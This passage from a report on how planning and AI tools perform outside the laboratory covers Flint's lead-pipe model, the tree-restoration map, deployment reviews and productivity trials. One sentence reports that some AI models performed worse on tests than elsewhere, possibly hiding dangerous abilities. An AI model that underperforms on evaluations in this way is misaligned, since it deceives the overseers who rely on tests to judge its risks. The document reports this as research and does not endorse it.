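*Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate Covid-19 vaccinations?* (2021) describes an even simpler mistake in another vaccination programme. The software gave priority to older people, but it replaced the age of anyone under 80 with a random value between 80 and 100, while people over 80 kept their true age. If the random values were evenly spread, a person under 80 would have ranked ahead of an 81-year-old 95% of the time. Checking the first page of the queue would probably have revealed the error.

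### Flint's lead pipes

In Flint, Michigan, the city caused the delay by setting aside a tool that worked. Lead leached into the drinking water after the city changed its water supply in 2014. Crews had to replace the lead and galvanized steel pipes that connected homes to the mains, but nobody knew which homes had them. The city's old maps were wrong almost half the time.

Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, describe their model, which uses property records, water tests and the results of earlier digs to estimate the chance that a home has a hazardous pipe. Crews had been digging where they expected lead, so their results would have made the model overestimate how much there was elsewhere. The researchers therefore asked the city to check homes in other areas, using a cheap method that exposes pipes with jets of water. They also tested the model on whole neighbourhoods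 left out of its training data, which avoided the flaw that Ploton and colleagues found in forest maps.

In 2018, the engineering firm AECOM took over the programme and stopped using the model. The counts come from *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), which Route Fifty reprinted from *The Atlantic*.

| Period and area | Homes checked | Hazardous pipes found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
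| 2017, whole city, mostly following the model | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70.5% |
| 2018 to mid-December, whole city, without the model | 10,531 | 1,567 | 14.9% |
| January–August 2018, Fifth Ward | 163 | 156 | 96% |
| January–August 2018, Second Ward | 1,220 | 46 | 4% |

The change was partly deliberate. Mayor Karen Weaver wanted crews to work in every ward and to dig at every house on the blocks they chose. Residents had complained that crews dug at a neighbour's house but not theirs. AECOM's project manager, Alan Wong, said that people in Flint would not trust a computer model's prediction that their pipes were safe. Their distrust was understandable, because officials had long dismissed their complaints about the water.

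The project also had ordinary organizational failures. The old and new teams had no time together to hand over the work. Wong said his firm had received only a "heat map" of the city, but Webb and colleagues write that the firm had the predictions. Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, sent Wong five emails in early 2018 and got no answer.

Treating the wards equally produced very uneven results because the lead pipes were concentrated in a few of them. In 2018, crews dug at 1,565 homes in the five precincts they visited most, but at only 74 in the five precincts where the model predicted the most hazardous pipes. Families in the latter precincts still had lead pipes while crews uncovered copper elsewhere.

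Webb and colleagues also calculate the cost. Contractors received $5,000 for a replacement and $3,000 for a dig that found a safe pipe, so replacing $N$ pipes at a hit rate of $r$ costs

$$C = 5{,}000\,N + 3{,}000\,N\left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right)$$

At a hit rate of 70%, each replacement costs about $6,300. At 15%, it costs $22,000.

The hit rate would have fallen somewhat anyway, because crews in 2017 had already replaced many of the pipes that were easiest to find. But the results by ward show that plenty remained. Water Online (2019) quotes a report that the 2018 method did worse than choosing homes at random, according to an analysis filed in court.

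The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had taken the city to court over the programme. NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update* reports that Flint agreed in February 2019 to return to the model. The hit rate rose from 15% to 70%, according to Ahmad's *Flint replaces more lead pipes using predictive model, researchers say*. The researchers had an interest in this result and later founded a company to sell such models, but the excavation records are public. The hit rate fell when the city dropped the model and recovered when the city returned to it, which is strong evidence by the standards of a case without a control group.

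The model was better at ranking homes by risk than at estimating how many had hazardous pipes. In the five precincts where crews dug most in 2018, it had predicted about 300 hazardous pipes, but crews found about 130. Schwartz also estimated in late 2018 that 4,964 to 6,119 homes still had hazardous pipes. NRDC's *Flint Forever Changed the Way America Thinks About Drinking Water* reports 21,093 excavations and 8,029 replacements by the end of March 2019, in a city with 28,500 active water accounts. By the end of 2020, the city had dug at about 26,000 homes and replaced nearly 10,000 pipes. Even if every home still unchecked then had a hazardous pipe, the number remaining in early 2019 could not have been much above 4,500.

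Those totals also give a hit rate of only about 40% from April 2019 to the end of 2020, which is to be expected once crews had dealt with the most likely homes and moved on to the others.

They also weaken the argument about cost. Because Flint ended up digging at nearly every home, the order of the digs made little difference to how much it spent on digging where there was no lead. The model's main benefit was then to shorten the time that families spent with lead pipes. To save money as well, the city would have had to leave some homes unchecked and persuade their residents to accept a prediction, and Weaver had good reason to doubt that they would.

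The city also missed later deadlines despite having a good ranking, and a federal court held it in contempt in March 2024, according to NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*. The state took over the remaining work, and the city and state met the final deadline of August 2025.

### A map of where trees could grow

The dispute over tree planting concerns a global map of potential tree cover. In *The global tree restoration potential* (2019), Jean-François Bastin and colleagues measured tree cover on satellite photographs of more than 78,000 plots in protected areas. They trained a random forest model to predict tree cover from soil and climate, then applied it to the rest of the world's land. After subtracting existing trees, cropland and cities, they found room for another 0.9 billion hectares of tree canopy, which could store 205 billion tonnes of carbon. They called tree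 restoration the most effective climate solution to date.

Joseph Veldman and 45 co-authors replied in the same journal that the carbon figure was about five times too high. Grassland already stores a lot of carbon underground, and they argued that the estimate was too high partly because it counted much of this carbon as a gain. If a hectare holds 100 tonnes before planting and 110 afterwards, the gain is 10 tonnes. They added that trees in snowy regions can warm the climate, because they are darker than the snow they cover and absorb more sunlight.

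Their other main objection was that the map treated savannas and natural grasslands as places to restore forest. Many of these landscapes are ancient, and fire and grazing animals keep them open. Planting trees there can destroy the habitat of plants and animals that need light, and can take pasture from herders. The map excluded cropland but not grazing land, and it had no information on who owned or used the land. Bastin and colleagues had acknowledged in the original paper that they could not tell how much of the area was truly available.

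They replied that they had trained the model on protected areas, including savannas where fires and wild animals still limit the trees, so it often predicted scattered trees rather than closed forest. They also said that the map showed what the land could support and was not a recommendation to plant everywhere. A 2020 correction changed "most effective" to one of the most effective ways of removing carbon.

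This defence is reasonable if the map is judged as science. A planting agency could use it to avoid places where trees would die. But the map includes no information about grassland species or herders, and an agency that looked only for the largest gain in tree cover could choose the land that the critics wanted to protect. A country that used the map for planning would need to add that information itself.

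Later research partly supports each side. In 2023, Lidong Mo and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the map, estimated that the world's forests could hold another 226 billion tonnes of carbon outside farmland and cities, which is close to the original total. However, they found that 61% of this potential was in existing forests that could recover if people left them alone, so planting would account for much less than the 2019 figure suggested.

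The critics' worry about grasslands has more support. In 2024, Kate Parr, Mariska te Beest and Nicola Stevens examined pledges under AFR100, an African programme to restore 100 million hectares of land. They found that about 70 million hectares of the pledged area, which is larger than France, lay in savannas and other non-forest ecosystems. A pledge does not mean that trees have been planted, and some restoration projects involve little planting. AFR100 began in 2015, four years before the map, so the map cannot have caused the programme, but it may have made such pledges look better founded than they were.

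Eric Coleman and colleagues studied decades of government tree planting in Himachal Pradesh, in northern India, and reported in 2021 that it had not increased forest cover on average. It had slightly reduced the share of broadleaved trees, which local people value for fodder and firewood. That programme did not use Bastin's map either, but it shows that planting trees can fail to expand a forest and can make it less useful to local people.

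### Who could have known, and what fame hides

In all four cases, somebody could have found the main problem from information that existed at the time.

| Case | Who could have seen the problem | Information they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Boston's school hours | the district and the MIT team | reactions to a draft that named each school's hours |
| Stanford's vaccines | the hospital's leaders | the number of residents among the top 5,000 |
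| Flint's pipes in 2018 | the city and AECOM | the results of 2017 and the predictions for each precinct |
| The tree map | grassland ecologists and herders | maps of natural grassland and records of land use |

The information was easiest to get at Stanford, where one count would have been enough. In Flint, the monthly hit rate stayed below 20% throughout 2018, so the first month's digs should have been warning enough. Boston needed to ask thousands of families a specific question but had asked a general one. The tree map was the hardest to check because no one has good worldwide records of land use, although ecologists recognized the grassland problem as soon as they saw the map.

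We can't tell from these cases how often planning tools fail. If 20 of 1,000 tools fail badly, and reporters cover half of those failures and 1 in 100 of the other tools, readers will hear of 10 failures and about 10 successes. They may conclude that half of all such tools fail, when the true figure is 2%. By March 2019, more than 40 other districts and the state of Rhode Island had begun exploring Boston's system, according to Sparks. Louisville became famous, but most of the others did not, so nobody can add up their results from news stories.

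People also introduce errors when they retell famous cases. The AI Incident Database labels Stanford's formula "machine learning", although the database also describes the formula as rules-based. Anyone who used such labels to count machine learning failures would wrongly include this case.

Hidden failures are a more serious gap. Stanford's residents were doctors who could compare notes by email and gather in front of cameras. If a formula had passed over the night cleaners at a smaller hospital, newspapers might never have reported it. In Flint, a family in the Fifth Ward could see that no crew had come, but could not see that a model had ranked its street near the top of the list.

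## Reviews and surveys of what happens after the laboratory

Researchers have to collect many studies to estimate how often planning tools fail. The simplest measure is how many of the proposed tools anyone has tried outside the laboratory.

### How many proposals reach the field

*Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) reviews 112 papers on AI agents for social good. Most of these agents plan, monitor, allocate resources or persuade people, in areas such as disaster response and public health. The researchers searched four databases for work related to each of the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals and found 177 candidate papers. They excluded 65, mostly for not describing an agent.

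| What the paper reports | Papers |
|---|---|
| A concept only | 46 |
| A simulation only | 33 |
| A small-scale test | 23 |
| A field deployment | 5 |
| Various | 4 |

(The categories add up to 111, so one paper is missing.) Only 28 papers, or 25%, report any real-world test, and some of those tests were studies with recruited volunteers. The five field deployments make up 4.5% of the total.

These counts are approximate. Two language models labelled every paper from its title and abstract, and one of the researchers labelled 50 papers without seeing the models' answers. Each model's deployment label matched the researcher's for 70% of those 50 papers. The sample was deliberately difficult because it included many papers on which the two models had disagreed. The final count uses the researcher's labels for those 50 papers and a model's labels for the other 62.

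The count would miss a pilot mentioned only in a paper's main text, or a tool that a city adopted a year after the paper was published. Two-thirds of the papers date from 2024 to 2026, so many of the tools have had little time to reach the field. Older papers were only slightly more likely to report a test, but their abstracts would not show any use that began after publication.

The review also found that 82 of the 112 papers do not specify where the tool would operate, and only 14 name a particular country, city, region or population. Of the 39 papers on peace, justice and public institutions, only one is that specific. Nobody can say who would bear a plan's burdens, or how they could object, without knowing where the plan would be carried out.

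### From a published plan to a result

Conservation researchers asked a similar question much earlier. In 2008, Andrew Knight and colleagues reviewed published assessments of which areas to protect and sent questionnaires to the researchers who wrote them. About two-thirds of the assessments led to no conservation action, mainly because most of the researchers had never planned for it.

Asking authors what happened later can reveal uses that an abstract misses, although authors may define action loosely. Knight's one-third is therefore not comparable with the 4.5% for AI agents. If Nemkova and colleagues wrote to the authors in a few years, they might find many more deployments. Neither figure is a failure rate, because the fact that nobody carried out a plan doesn't show that it would have worked badly.

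In 2018, Emma McIntosh and colleagues searched about 10,000 articles for evidence of what systematic conservation plans had achieved. They read 1,209 in full and found 43 studies that reported outcomes, but only three had a design rigorous enough for the review. So researchers seldom publish a careful check of whether a plan worked, even when it leads to action.

### Test scores and usefulness

General-purpose AI is widely used, but its test scores may not predict how useful or safe it will be for its users. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap and give several reasons for it. A model may have seen the test questions during training, or it may find shortcuts in multiple-choice questions. In experiments, some models also performed worse in tests than in other settings, which could hide a dangerous ability.

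Many tests also leave out the user. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models' benchmark scores hardly changed, but their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the errors included unsafe medical advice and support for conspiracy theories.

An average score can also hide differences between places. In another study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. An aid agency in Ethiopia that chose a model by its average score could greatly overestimate how much the model knows about local culture.

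Bengio and colleagues cover evidence from before December 2025, so newer models may no longer make some of these mistakes. But better models do not automatically close the gap between test results and performance in real use. A test on which most models score near the maximum can no longer distinguish between them.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects cases in which systems did well on a benchmark but disappointed in use, and identifies three recurring problems. The paper gives the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24 in different places.

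The first problem is measuring a convenient substitute for the real goal. For example, software that selected patients for extra care in the United States judged how ill they were by the cost of their treatment. It selected too few Black patients because the health system had spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. The second problem is measuring only immediate performance, and the third is reporting averages that hide harm to particular groups.

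To address the second problem, Mondal and Bhardwaj define a tool's utility as a change in what a person can do:

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

The measured effect of a planning tool depends on which "before" and "after" are compared. Suppose a dispatcher needs 10 hours to redraw a set of bus routes by hand and 6 hours with new software. After a year of using the software, the dispatcher is out of practice and needs 13 hours without it. The software still saves time on ordinary days, but when it breaks down, the job takes 3 hours longer than it did before the district adopted it. A test that measured only the time taken with the software would not detect this loss.

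The collection is weak evidence that such problems are common, because Mondal and Bhardwaj looked for cases with a gap. Many of the cases also rest on studies from 2023 or earlier. The claim that AI summaries harm students' memory rests on memory research from 2006 and 2011 that did not involve AI summaries. This research makes the harm plausible but does not document it in a deployment.

### Expected and measured benefits

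Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, compares what people expected from AI tools with what later studies measured.

| Tool | Expected or advertised | Measured later |
|---|---|---|
| Programming assistants, experienced developers | 24% less time per task | 19% more time |
| DAX, which drafts doctors' notes | 5 minutes saved per visit | about 46 seconds per patient in one study, no significant saving in a randomized trial |
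| Epic's first sepsis model | AUC of 0.76–0.83 | AUC of 0.63 |
| IBM's Watson for Oncology | up to 96% agreement with specialists | 49% agreement |

The programming result comes from a randomized trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, using AI tools from early 2025. They expected AI to reduce the time each task took by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. The tasks therefore took about 57% longer than the developers had expected (1.19 / 0.76 ≈ 1.57).

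Some of the other comparisons are less fair. The 96% for Watson concerned lung cancer, while the 49% came from a Korean study of colon cancer. Counting treatments that Watson listed as worth considering raises the Korean figure to 66%. For DAX, the advertised five minutes may include work other than writing notes. Doctors in the study that measured the 46 seconds spent only 5.3 minutes per patient on documentation before they had the tool, so saving five minutes on notes alone would have nearly eliminated the task. They also spent more time on records after hours once they had the tool, so some of the work may have moved to the evening.

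The randomized trial involved 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). It also tested a competing tool, Nabla, which reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5%. But doctors used the tools in only about a third of visits. If a tool saves time only when doctors use it, and notes take equally long in all visits, then

$$\text{overall saving} = \text{share of visits with the tool} \times \text{saving per use}$$

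A saving of 9.5% over all visits would therefore mean a saving of roughly 30% in the visits where doctors used Nabla. The larger problem could be that doctors left the tool unused in most visits, but a hospital that looked only at the overall figure might conclude that the tool was weak. However, doctors may have chosen the visits where the tool helped most, so wider use might not bring the same saving.

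Lobentanzer concludes that people systematically expect too much, but does not explain how the studies were selected. In one of them, a controlled trial of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, developers finished a task 56% faster but underestimated their gain, putting it at about 35%. They all wrote the same small web server, so the trial was close to a laboratory test. It differs from the METR trial in the tool, the task and the developers' experience, any of which could explain the opposite results.

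### Newer tools and the programming result

The 19% slowdown, which probably no longer holds, has become one of the best-known examples of AI disappointing in use. Bengio and colleagues cite it, and Lobentanzer calls it the sharpest illustration of the gap.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

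METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 70 tasks and 50% on another 30 of the same length. The average saving is

$$0.7 \times 5\% + 0.3 \times 50\% = 18.5\%$$

If developers submit only the first 70 tasks, the experiment will show a saving of 5%. This is the reverse of what happened in the Opower trials, where keen organisations joined early and made the programme look better than it was. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off other developers.

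An outside analysis of the same data supports METR's suspicion. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates an average speedup of 6%, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers were most likely to hold back tasks of this kind.

People who use the tools report far larger gains. In a survey METR published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates can be. In the first trial, developers still believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster. Doctors also misjudge how much time they save. In a study of 252 physicians that Lobentanzer cites,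 86.5% thought an AI tool had reduced their time on documentation, but they were no more likely to have saved time than the others.

The survey therefore shows that users value the tools, but it is weak evidence for a threefold speedup. Both METR experiments used tools from 2025, and today's models are much more capable. The second version of Epic's sepsis model has done better in tests than the first, so the older figure in Lobentanzer's comparison is a poor guide to the current product.

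### Benefits that held up in use

Lobentanzer cites a field study of 5,172 customer support workers in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Less experienced workers gained the most, while the most experienced sometimes gave slightly worse answers. A company could therefore expect a gain above 15% if most of its staff are new and below 15% if most are veterans.

A 2024 review by Ryan Han and colleagues was more favourable still. It covered 86 randomized trials of AI in clinical practice, and in 70 of them (81%) the main result was positive, usually because doctors detected or diagnosed more with the software's help. The trials involved real patients, so the benefits held outside the laboratory. However, most trials took place at a single centre, and better detection does not always lead to better health.

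This success rate may also be too high, because researchers and journals often prefer to publish positive results. Suppose researchers run 100 trials and half of them succeed. If 80% of the successes are published but only 20% of the failures, readers will see 40 successes and 10 failures, a success rate of 80%. Nobody knows whether the real trials followed this pattern, and 81% could be close to the truth. To find out, reviewers would need a list of all the trials that researchers started.

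### Incidents without a total

Newspapers tend to favor stories of failure over stories of success, but they can still miss a quiet failure, such as a routing pilot that a district abandons after a month. Nemkova and colleagues found little systematic discussion of failures or abandoned deployments in the 112 papers they reviewed, so ordinary failures can go unrecorded in both the press and the research literature.

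Incident databases collect reports of harm, many of them from the news. They are useful for finding out what can go wrong, but they do not record how many people used each tool without trouble. The number of reports depends on three things:

$$\text{reports} = \text{uses} \times \text{harms per use} \times \text{share of harms reported}$$

Suppose a database lists 10 incidents with a routing tool in one year and 30 the next, while use grows from one million trips to six million. Reports per million trips fell from 10 to 5, but someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the tool had become three times as dangerous. The tool may have become safer, or people may have become half as likely to report a problem, and the database cannot show which.

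Bengio and colleagues describe the same difficulty with AI-generated scams and fraud. These are well documented, but systematic data on how common they are is lacking. Waymo's crash record is more informative because it includes the miles driven and does not depend on newspapers reporting each crash.

For planning tools, a public list of pilots, drawn up before anyone knows the results, would serve much the same purpose. The US government already has part of such a list, because federal agencies report their uses of AI and distinguish pilots from tools in full operation. Researchers could take all the pilots from one year and count how many were in full operation three years later. They could then ask the people responsible for the pilots that had disappeared what had happened, as Knight and colleagues did.
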